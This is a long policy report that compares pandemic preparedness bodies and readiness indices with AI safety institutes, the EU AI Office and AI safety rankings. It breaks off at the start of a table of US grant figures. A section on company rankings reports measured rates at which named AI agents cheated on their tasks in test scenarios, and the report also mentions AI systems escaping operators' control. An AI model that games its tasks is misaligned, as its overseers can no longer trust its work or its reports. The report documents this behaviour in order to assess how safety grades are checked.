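# What the record of pandemic preparedness institutions implies for AI risk institutions

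## What were the pandemic bodies for, and which AI bodies resemble them?

Pandemic preparedness is the capacity that governments and international organisations build before an outbreak to prevent, detect and respond to it. It includes laboratories and disease surveillance, legal duties to report, stockpiles of masks and drugs, written plans, and money available at short notice. By the end of 2019 many institutions existed for this purpose, and most of the international ones came out of one of three outbreaks: SARS in 2003, the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014. COVID-19 then tested all of these institutions within a few months.

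An AI risk institution is a public or international body tasked with assessing or reducing serious harms from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or systems that escape their operators' control. Nearly all of these bodies date from November 2023 or later, and none has yet faced an emergency on the scale of a pandemic. This report compares them with the pandemic bodies because those have. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, also draws on COVID-19, as one of three case studies of crisis response alongside the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017.

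### The pandemic bodies in place by 2019

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, began work in 1948 and oversees the rules. The main ones are the International Health Regulations (IHR), a binding, treaty-like agreement on how states detect, report and respond to health threats that cross borders. When SARS, a new respiratory disease, emerged, the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report it. SARS killed nearly 800 people, and in May 2005 WHO's member states agreed on a much broader version, which took effect in 2007. It requires 196 states to maintain basic surveillance and response capacities, and to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency.

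The same rules let WHO's director-general raise a formal alarm by declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The director-general first consults a committee of experts, and after a declaration can issue recommendations on matters such as travel and trade, which states are free to decline. The first declaration was for H1N1, in 2009. Four more followed before 2020, one for polio, one for Zika and two for Ebola. The experts who reviewed the H1N1 response concluded in 2011 that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

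Two schemes scored countries on their readiness. For years states had graded their own progress under the International Health Regulations (IHR). The Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, almost all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and led to calls for an outside check. In 2016 WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), in which foreign experts and the country's own officials together score 19 areas, such as laboratories and immunisation, from one to five. Taking part is voluntary, and more than a hundred countries had done so by the end of 2019.

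The Global Health Security (GHS) Index assesses countries without needing an invitation from them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produce it, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used published documents to score 195 countries on 140 questions, then ranked the countries. The first edition came out in October 2019, a few weeks before the first known COVID-19 cases.

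The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's job was to warn the world. WHO and the World Bank set it up in 2018, after a UN task force on the lessons of Ebola recommended independent monitoring. The board consists of politicians, officials and scientists, and it can exert influence only through publicity. Its first annual report, *A World at Risk*, appeared in September 2019 and warned of a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people.

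Money had arrived late in West Africa, and two funds were meant to prevent a repeat. WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies, created in 2015, holds voluntary contributions from donors so that the agency can send out small sums within about a day. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility opened in 2017 to serve the poorest countries. Private investors bought $320 million of bonds that earned interest, but they stood to lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak crossed thresholds for deaths, growth and spread across borders. Such a threshold is a trigger, meaning a condition agreed in advance that requires a stated action once it is met.

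Ebola also showed that a promising vaccine could go years without a trial because no company expected to earn much from it. The governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in January 2017 to pay for this neglected stage of development. CEPI began with known threats such as Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS, a relative of SARS. It also funded techniques that might allow a quick response to a previously unknown disease.

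Everything else was up to national governments, which run the hospitals and control the borders. Their institutions are older and have more varied origins. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) grew out of a malaria programme and opened in 1946. The US began its national stockpile of medical supplies in 1999, largely out of fear of bioterrorism. After SARS, China built an online system through which hospitals report infections, and the European Union opened a disease control centre in Stockholm in 2005. The United Kingdom rewrote its influenza pandemic strategy in 2011 in light of H1N1. The African Union opened its own disease control agency in 2017, after Ebola.

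### The scale of the test

Governments have reported a little over 7 million COVID-19 deaths to WHO. That number depends on testing and death registration, which are limited in much of the world. Researchers therefore also estimate excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would have been expected without the pandemic. This includes people who died of the disease without being tested and people who died because hospitals were full. Deaths that lockdowns prevented, such as those on the roads, lower the estimate.

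In 2022, WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million, compared with 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, first estimated 18.2 million for the same period and lowered this to 15.9 million in 2024. *The Economist* continued its modelling into later years, and its central estimate reached about 27 million, with a very wide margin of error.

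Much of the disagreement comes from countries without complete death records, where modellers have to infer the toll from other data. India is the most important case. WHO estimated about 4.7 million excess deaths there by the end of 2021, roughly ten times the official count, and the Indian government rejected the method. Still, all the main estimates of the global toll are far above the reported figure, and the true toll is probably two to four times that figure.

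### The AI institutions in late 2026

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK government founded the first in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and has since renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry rather than an independent regulator.

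The institute's central activity is pre-deployment testing, in which it examines frontier models, the most capable at a given time, before their developers release them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but note that it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and so relies on their goodwill.

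The British institute's role grew in the autumn of 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the institute is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. The government worries that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies it has planned for. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

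The American institute also dates from the months after Bletchley Park and sits in the Department of Commerce, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the change came with a stronger emphasis on the commercial potential of AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as the Department of Commerce explains, and the center became CAISSI, which NIST describes in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

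CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, and in 2026 it examined GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST directs it to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and the British institute has no comparable task.

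CAISSI's place in the US government is unsettled. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In October, CBS News reported that President Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (*Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not made it public in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

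The European Union's AI Office is different because it enforces a law. The European Commission created it in early 2024 to oversee general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the office. A panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. Under the Act's timetable, the power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

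Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten countries other than the UK, including France and Japan. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link such institutes in an international network, which first met that November in San Francisco. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no authority over its members, who compare testing methods and run joint exercises.

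Two international bodies gather scientific evidence on AI. The Bletchley Park summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU. The writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its stated purpose is to help governments with an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

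The other body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its reports are likewise supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments, companies and others, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which would add common principles on human control, openness about risks and independent checks.

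The last kind of institution is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a company describes how it plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. A framework typically names a dangerous capability and lists the safeguards the company will put in place once a model has it. In form it is a trigger, but the company both writes the condition and judges whether a model has met it. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The frameworks remain mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. The US government has relied further on the companies. ABC News reported that in September 2026 Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact.

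### Matching the two sets

An AI safety institute's work resembles a JEE in that outside experts examine something with the permission of whoever is responsible for it, but they examine a company's product rather than a country's health system. The closest counterpart to the GHS Index is probably the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, which has given AI companies letter grades since 2024. No established review scores how ready governments are for an AI emergency.

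The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel are meant to warn, like the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, but the board also told governments what to do, which the two AI bodies are not supposed to do. The Alignment Project resembles CEPI on a smaller scale. The British institute started this fund in 2025 with foreign and private partners to pay for research on keeping AI systems under control.

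Other functions of the pandemic bodies have no AI counterpart. No official can declare an international AI emergency as WHO's director-general can declare a PHEIC, and no international fund is set up to pay for the response to one. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to fill part of this gap by giving AI institutes formal mandates for crisis response and defining in advance the conditions that trigger emergency decisions.

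At the national level, members of the British House of Lords asked their government in September 2026 for emergency powers such as a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). On 19 October the government proposed a more modest step, an amendment that would help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with the detailed rules to come later (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

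| Function | Pandemic side, 2019 | Nearest AI counterpart, late 2026 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set binding rules | WHO and the IHR, 196 states | EU AI Office, under the AI Act | No binding rules beyond the EU's reach that most states share |
| Declare an emergency | WHO director-general, through a PHEIC | None; scientists can send a formal alert to the EU AI Office | No international alarm |
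| Score readiness | JEE and GHS Index, for countries | AI safety institutes, for models; AI Safety Index, for companies | No established score for governments' readiness |
| Warn | Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | *International AI Safety Report*; UN scientific panel | Neither recommends specific policies |
| Pay quickly | WHO contingency fund; World Bank facility | None | No standing international fund |
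| Develop remedies | CEPI | Alignment Project; the institutes' own research | Small, and with no product as definite as a vaccine |
| Act at home | National agencies, plans and stockpiles | UK AI Security Institute with the National Cyber Security Centre; CAISSI; developers' frameworks | Response plans still in progress; the British and American institutes cannot order a model's shutdown |

Several pandemic failures happened in bodies that existed, had a clear task and in some cases had money, so a gap in the table is not the same as a failure. This report uses four words to grade how likely AI institutions are to repeat each failure.

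A failure is *already seen* if it has happened in at least one AI institution and is on the public record, even if no catastrophe followed. It is *likely* if the causes of the pandemic failure are present on the AI side and no working remedy is in place, but nothing has happened yet that would expose the problem. It is *uncertain* if the evidence is mixed or the answer depends on something undecided, such as a bill before a parliament. It is *unlikely* if the cause is missing on the AI side or a safeguard against it already works. Each verdict covers one failure, so the same institution can do badly on one and well on another.

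## Did the countries ranked best prepared do best?

The United States and the United Kingdom ranked first and second in the Global Health Security (GHS) Index of October 2019. Seven months later, both had lost more people to COVID-19, relative to population, than most other rich countries. This is the best-known fact about the index, but it is limited evidence because two countries are a small sample and the first death counts were poor. Researchers have since compared the whole ranking with what happened. Their findings range from better-prepared countries doing worse to better-prepared countries doing better, mostly because the studies used different estimates of deaths and adjusted differently for age and wealth.

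### How the index scored countries

A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries drew up the framework for the Global Health Security Index, as Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*. It sorts 34 indicators into six categories: preventing the emergence of pathogens, detecting outbreaks early, responding quickly, treating the sick, following international norms, and the "risk environment". The last category covers a country's politics, economy, infrastructure and general public health, and it mattered more than the other five. Researchers used published documents to score each country from 0 to 100 in each category, then took a weighted average of the six scores. Countries that averaged 66.7 or more counted as "most prepared".

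The US scored 83.5 and the UK 77.9, followed by the Netherlands (75.6), Australia (75.5) and Canada (75.3). The US came first in four of the six categories. The UK came first in rapid response, with 91.9, although its national plan was for influenza. Both ranked lower on risk environment, with the US 19th and the UK 26th.

Relying on public documents let the researchers cover countries that would never have invited inspectors, and it let outsiders check the scoring. But a country could earn points for a plan that nobody could carry out, and it got no credit for undocumented capacity.

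The index's makers never claimed that the top scorers were safe. The average score was 40.2, and only 51.9 among the 60 high-income countries. *Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) sharply criticises the order in which the index ranked countries, but accepts that its general warning about an unprepared world was right.

### The first comparisons, and why they misled

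Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people and the share of patients who had recovered as of 15 May 2020. They averaged the four rankings and compared the result with the index. The US came 32nd, the UK 35th and the Netherlands last. New Zealand, only 35th in the worldwide index, came first, with Australia second and South Korea, which had fought MERS in 2015, third. The rank correlation was −0.41, meaning that countries ranked higher on the index tended to do worse.

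This was a quick comparison from the first wave, and its measures were rough. New Zealand's recovery rate came out at 124 per cent, which would mean more recoveries than cases. The numbers of tests and recoveries also depend on record-keeping as much as on how well a country fared.

Studies that looked only at deaths found the same pattern, though. They usually report a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1, and here a positive r means that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. Baum and colleagues found r = 0.35 between index scores and death rates up to 19 October 2020. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so the pattern was not due to one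 team's way of scoring.

Countries with good laboratories and death registers find more of their COVID-19 deaths, which could explain why these numbers seem to show that preparing for a pandemic makes it worse. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, divided each country's reported deaths by an estimate of its true COVID-19 deaths. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had reported 74.6 per cent of their estimated deaths and sub-Saharan Africa 8.8 per cent. If two countries had the same true toll but reported at these two rates, one would report more than eight times as many deaths as the other.

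Countries with higher preparedness scores reported deaths more completely, even when compared with countries of similar income. A 10 per cent higher score went with a death reporting rate about 10.6 per cent higher. After the researchers corrected for undercounting and age, the relationship between scores and death rates reversed. A 10 per cent higher score went with a death rate 15.7 per cent lower 100 days after a country's first case and 10.3 per cent lower at 300 days, though the uncertainty range of the second estimate reached zero.

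*Strengthening national capacities for pandemic preparedness* (Duong, King and colleagues, 2021) compared reported cases and deaths in 195 countries over the twelve weeks after each country's first case, controlling for region, income, age structure and population size. Countries with higher GHS scores had fewer cases and deaths per million, but only in the first eight weeks. The link also held only in countries with fewer than 69.4 million people, which leaves out the 20 largest, including the US.

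Duong and colleagues suggest that staff, laboratories and plans already in place matter most at the start, and that factors the index doesn't measure, such as public trust, matter more later. They suspect that a single national score hides too much regional variation in very large countries. Undercounting by low-scoring countries should have worked against their finding, which makes it a little more convincing. But the finding still depends on official counts from the spring of 2020, when few countries could test widely.

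The correlation between index scores and death rates depends on the date chosen, even within one region. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the major EU countries plus the UK. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (r = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (r = −0.55).

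Counting studies is therefore a poor way to judge the index. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which dealt with mortality. Seven of the 12 linked higher scores to higher mortality, three found no link and three linked higher scores to lower mortality, with one study in two groups because its result changed over time. Raw death counts produce a majority against the index whenever the best-scoring countries also record deaths most completely and have the oldest populations.

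### Twelve preparedness measures and no association

The most ambitious test, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022), tried to remove both distortions. It covered 177 countries from January 2020 to the end of September 2021. It analysed the infection rate (infections per head) separately from the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infections that end in death), because preparedness might affect them differently. For both it used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which correct for missed cases and unreported deaths.

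They then calculated what each country's figures would have been under average conditions for factors that governments can do little about, at least quickly. For infections, these factors included the season, altitude, population density and national income. For fatality, they included age, body weight, smoking and existing illness. The remaining differences between countries were those that preparedness might explain.

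In one study, none of 12 measures of preparedness, taken from the GHS Index, the JEE and their components, had a meaningful association with infection or fatality rates. Nor did measures of health-care capacity, such as hospital beds per head and health spending. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all had low preparedness scores and low adjusted rates of infection and death.

Three social conditions did go with fewer infections: trust in government, trust between people, and low corruption. None predicted how likely an infected person was to die. Trust between people, measured as the share of survey respondents who agree that most people can be trusted, accounted for 16.5 per cent of the variation in infections, against 7.4 per cent for trust in government. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that there might have been 40.3 per cent fewer infections worldwide (uncertainty range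 24.3 to 51.4) if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, which is at about the 75th percentile. For trust in government, the figure was 12.9 per cent (5.7 to 17.8).

Both percentages hold only if trust caused the difference, and the study cannot show that. It compares whole countries, and Bollyky and colleagues state that they did not design it to find causes. Low trust between people tends to occur alongside income inequality and corruption, so its association with infections may be due to one of those. Trust in science had no significant association with infections, though one might expect it to matter at least as much.

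Trust could plausibly work through vaccination, since countries with more trust vaccinated more of their people where vaccines were available. But the association already held in the first ten months, before vaccines, so vaccination cannot fully explain it.

These results call for caution because the factors in the analysis did not explain 60.6 per cent of the variation in infection rates or 44.4 per cent of the variation in fatality. Age structure alone accounted for 46.7 per cent of the variation in fatality, far more than anything a health ministry controls.

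### Adjusting the death toll for age

The best result for the index comes from a study of deaths alone. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used IHME's estimates of excess mortality for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. Excess mortality deals with undercounting, at least in principle. For age they used the comparative mortality ratio (CMR), which divides a country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each of its age groups had died at the rate of a reference country:

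CMR = D ÷ (u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ)

D is the country's excess deaths, u₁ is the COVID-19 death rate of the youngest age group in the reference country, and p₁ is the number of people of that age in the country under study. Higher subscripts refer to older age groups, up to the oldest. A CMR above 1 means the country did worse than the reference country would have done with the same population, and below 1 means it did better.

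Suppose that in the reference country 0.1 in every 1,000 people under 65 died, and 15 in every 1,000 people over 65. Two other countries each have 10 million people and 15,000 excess deaths, so both have a crude death rate of 1.5 per 1,000. In the first, 20 per cent of people are over 65. At the reference country's rates, its expected deaths are 2 million × 0.015 = 30,000 among the old and 8 million × 0.0001 = 800 among the rest, or 30,800, and its CMR is 15,000 ÷ 30,800, about 0.49. In the second, 4 per cent are over 65. Its expected deaths are 6,000 + 960 = 6,960, and its CMR is 15,000 ÷ 6,960, about 2.16. The first country had about half the deaths expected for its age structure, and the second had more than twice as many as expected.

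This matters for the index because rich countries tend to have both high scores and old populations. Before adjusting for age, Ledesma and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between score and excess mortality (r = 0.11), which could easily be due to chance. After the adjustment, higher scores went with fewer deaths than expected (r = −0.39), and the score accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation between countries.

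The reference country was the US, but substituting any of the 21 other countries with suitable data gave nearly identical CMRs. All of those countries are in Europe, North America or north-east Asia, however. In poorer countries the risk of death seems to rise less steeply with age, which would make the expected deaths of a young population too low and its CMR too high. Countries with young populations mostly score badly on the index, so this error would make the index look better at predicting deaths than it is.

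Even in this study, the top-ranked country, the US, did poorly. It had only the 41st lowest CMR among the 57 high-income countries.

### Does the better result survive?

Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the index for their main analysis, then reran it with the 2019 edition and found nearly identical results. The 2021 edition came out after the pandemic had begun, and the GHS Index team reported that governments built capacity "on the fly" during the emergency. A 2021 score could therefore partly measure a country's response to COVID-19 instead of what anyone could have known beforehand. The results from the 2019 edition largely resolve this concern.

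The study also came partly from the index's own team. Three of its eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which produces the index, and a fourth, Jennifer Nuzzo, co-wrote the 2019 index report. They declared no competing interests. These ties don't make the result wrong, and the researchers published the checks that weaken it. But they wrote that the study "confirms" the benefit of preparedness, which is too strong given those checks.

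A more serious problem is that the items closest to what most people mean by preparedness were much weaker predictors of mortality than the quality of government. The risk environment category had by far the strongest correlation with mortality (r = −0.59), and within it the strongest was for government effectiveness (−0.60). The correlation was −0.23 for having a national emergency plan, −0.12 for exercising response plans, and −0.03 for running an emergency operation. After an adjustment for income, the health system category no longer had a clear association with mortality. Well-governed countries with decent infrastructure did better in the pandemic, and the index awards points for both governance and infrastructure.

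The association between the index and the CMR also fell to about zero when excess mortality estimates from WHO or *The Economist* replaced IHME's, and only the risk environment category kept its link with lower mortality. In countries with scores below 40, IHME's estimates of excess deaths were generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues argue that WHO and *The Economist* rely too heavily on reported deaths, which poor countries undercount. They may be right, but almost all the figures for sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia come from statistical models, not death registers, so a correlation based on them partly reflects the modellers' assumptions about poor countries. IHME has since lowered its estimate of the global toll.

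The same problem affects the *Lancet* study, which used the same institute's modelling and reached the opposite conclusion. So the two best-known results are not independent, and they probably differ because of their methods. Bollyky and colleagues controlled for many more background conditions and analysed infections and fatality separately, while Ledesma and colleagues adjusted a single death toll for age and income.

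Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of incomplete death counts in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* by studying only 59 countries with complete monthly records from 2015 to 2024. Countries with higher preparedness scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association faded from 2022 on. Within advanced economies and within emerging ones, it was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the index and emerging ones 47.4, and much of the apparent effect of preparedness came from the difference between the two groups.

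Splitting a small sample makes any real effect harder to detect, and these 59 countries are richer than the world as a whole, so these results don't prove that preparedness is useless. Jang and colleagues found that two categories, early detection and risk environment, remained associated with lower mortality in 2021. Still, the index seems to measure mainly how rich and well run a country is. That helps somewhat in comparing Denmark with Chad, but it helps little in predicting whether Britain or New Zealand will cope better, and the ranking failed visibly on that kind of question.

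### What a preparedness score is for

Defenders of the scores have a reply that does not depend on any of these correlations. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that the JEE and the GHS Index were built to show governments and donors what a country lacked, such as laboratory staff, and not to forecast deaths. The capacities on the list are "necessary but not sufficient", because political leadership and public trust decide whether a government uses them. One country can reasonably ask another to have a working laboratory, but it cannot hold that country to account for having poor leaders.

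The reply is a good one for the JEE, whose reviewers meet a country's officials and whose scores feed into a national action plan. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* also fits the reply. It reports that in 96 countries JEE scores were of limited use for predicting COVID-19 outcomes, but higher scores went with lower mortality from other infectious diseases. A tool may therefore be sound for yearly outbreaks but fail for a once-in-a-century one.

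This defence is weaker for the GHS Index, which ranks countries. A government needs a list of its gaps to fix them, but it doesn't need to know its rank. Publishing a ranking invites readers to expect that the countries at the top will do better.

Evidence could also refute the claim that the capacities are "necessary but not sufficient", because if they are necessary, countries without them should do badly. Bollyky and colleagues argue that high scores were neither necessary nor sufficient, citing Burundi and other low scorers that did well. Whether they are right depends on how reliable the numbers for those countries are, and in a place like Burundi the numbers come largely from a model. New Zealand and Vietnam are better documented, but they had middling scores (54.0 and 49.1), so they show that a country can do well without a top score, but not that it can do well without the capacities.

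Baum and colleagues give ten reasons why the ranking failed. Most concern factors the index left out or treated lightly, such as geography, political leadership, inequality, sick pay and the strength of voluntary organisations. Their last reason, which seems the most important, is that the index assessed whether a country had a capacity but not whether the country was willing and able to use it. The US scored highly for training epidemiologists, but political interference kept the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from applying what its epidemiologists knew.

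Baum and colleagues want a better index that takes such things into account. Mahajan (2021), in *Casualties of preparedness*, thinks that better indicators would not be enough. She faults the idea of health security behind the index, in which preparedness means having the technical equipment to detect and contain disease, and the same template applies to every society. Countries drew on their own histories and institutions in responding to COVID-19, which a universal checklist cannot capture.

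The evidence supports part of each position. The most predictive items in the index were the broad social and political ones, as one would expect from both critiques. But those items came from an index, so measurement is not hopeless. Mahajan's argument also gives a health minister little to act on. Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2021), in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, conclude more narrowly that the gap between predicted and actual performance is a reason against using such an index to manage a crisis already under way.

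### Rankings of AI readiness

Researchers have begun to rank governments on AI safety. The *Global Index for AI Safety*, from a group led by the Beijing researcher Yi Zeng, appeared in February 2025. The United States came first with 76.0 points and the United Kingdom second with 74.6. The two countries held the same positions in the 2019 ranking of pandemic preparedness.

The repetition could be a coincidence, or could reflect that both countries do a great deal of AI research and founded AI safety institutes early. The ranking's method is a better reason for concern. Like the GHS Index, it gives countries points for what exists, in this case a national institute, relevant laws and signatures on international declarations. None of these shows whether an institute's findings change anything. They can also go out of date quickly. In the month the ranking appeared, the American and British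 governments both declined to sign the declaration of the international AI summit in Paris, and by the end of June both had renamed their institutes and changed the institutes' emphasis.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI*, published in 2024 and 2026, scores what governments have done separately from the policies they have adopted, which partly captures Baum and colleagues' distinction between having a capacity and using it. It also covers human rights, labour and bias, so it measures something broader than readiness for a catastrophe. The 2024 edition ranked the Netherlands first, ahead of both the US and the UK. When two rankings put different countries first, nobody can yet tell which is the better guide, because no country has had an AI emergency on the scale of a pandemic and so there is no equivalent of excess mortality to compare with the scores.

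Companies are easier to check than countries, because outsiders can test their products. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded developers on areas such as risk assessment, governance and planning for the most extreme risks. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports the rates at which AI agents cheated on their tasks across 25 test scenarios.

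| Company | Future of Life Institute grade, December 2025 | Gray Swan cheating rate, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C+ | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | D | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

For the companies' stronger models, the two columns roughly agree. The developers with the best grades had the models that cheated least, and the one with a D had a model that cheated in half of its runs. The GHS Index matched outcomes less well in its first year, but this comparison covers only four companies. A single grade can also hide large differences between a company's models. One of Google's models cheated in 8 per cent of runs and another in almost 63 per cent, more often than Grok. A customer who chose the second model because of Google's grade would have been misled, much like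 someone who relied on one national score for the whole of the US.

Cheating on a task is also a narrow measure, with little bearing on whether a company would delay a profitable release after a bad test result or tell a government about an accident. Failing to do either would be closer to the leadership failures that Baum and colleagues found missing from the GHS Index. The Future of Life Institute's graders mostly have to judge such conduct from documents and companies' own statements.

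### What would validate an AI ranking

The pandemic studies suggest that the graders would have to publish their grades first, and that somebody else would have to measure how models released afterwards behave, in tests that the companies neither run nor see in advance. If the graders do the measuring themselves, the result will raise the same doubts as the study by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues.

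Outside measurement also avoids an error in the early COVID-19 comparisons, which used raw death counts and so made countries with good death registers look worse than countries without them. Similarly, a company that monitors its systems closely will find and report more accidents than one that doesn't, so a regulator who ranked developers by reported incidents would probably penalize the careful ones.

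Incident counts need to be adjusted for exposure, as death counts were for age. If one company's agents do a hundred times as much work as another's, or have access to more sensitive systems, they will cause more incidents even if both companies take the same care. A fair comparison would divide each company's incidents by the number expected for its volume and type of work, using the same method as the CMR but with tasks in place of age groups. No one yet has reliable reference rates for this calculation, and the AI safety institutes could usefully produce them.

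A safety grade should also have to predict how a company's models behave better than the company's wealth does, or it adds nothing. The GHS Index lost most of its predictive power once Jang and colleagues separated rich economies from emerging ones, and a safety grade might do the same once someone allows for a company's money and staff.

A direct test of governments' preparedness will have to wait for an emergency, but smaller events can serve in the meantime. An assessor could record how many days pass between an institute's discovery of a dangerous flaw and the developer's repair, whether ministers acted on a warning, or how officials performed in an unannounced exercise. These measures show whether institutions are used, rather than whether they exist. They also avoid the difficulty that Stoto and colleagues raise, since one government cannot demand that another have good leaders but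 can ask how long the other took to answer a report.

The pandemic preparedness ranking rewarded capacity on paper, put the wrong countries at the top and gave readers too much confidence in them. An AI institution is *likely* to repeat this failure. The *Global Index for AI Safety* also gives credit for institutes, laws and signatures, and no one has tested its scores against how governments behave. The failure is not yet on record, because no emergency has tested whether the top-ranked countries would cope. The company grades have a somewhat better chance of avoiding it, since Gray Swan and others can keep measuring the products and show where a grade is wrong.

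## Did the money last between outbreaks?

A ranking describes a country at one moment, but laboratories and trained staff cost money every year. Governments usually provide that money after a frightening outbreak, then let it shrink and are unprepared for the next one. Public health officials call this pattern "panic and neglect." The United States, which came first in the 2019 ranking, has the best budget records for tracing it.

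### American grants before COVID-19

The American system grew out of panic about terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the federal government began paying state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies. The CDC runs these grants, which cover laboratories, disease tracking, staff and emergency plans. A separate programme pays hospitals and ambulance services to plan together.

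The state grants fell from $918 million in the 2003 fiscal year (Trust for America's Health, 2024) to $675 million by 2019 (Trust for America's Health, *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement*, 2019), according to the non-profit group, which campaigns for public health spending. Its annual funding review shows that hospital programmes received $515 million in 2003 (Trust for America's Health, 2024). The federal health department's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund Operating Plan for 2019* (HHS) shows $265 million for hospital preparedness in 2019. The table also converts these sums into 2024 dollars, using consumer prices.

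| Grants | 2003 | 2019 | 2024 |
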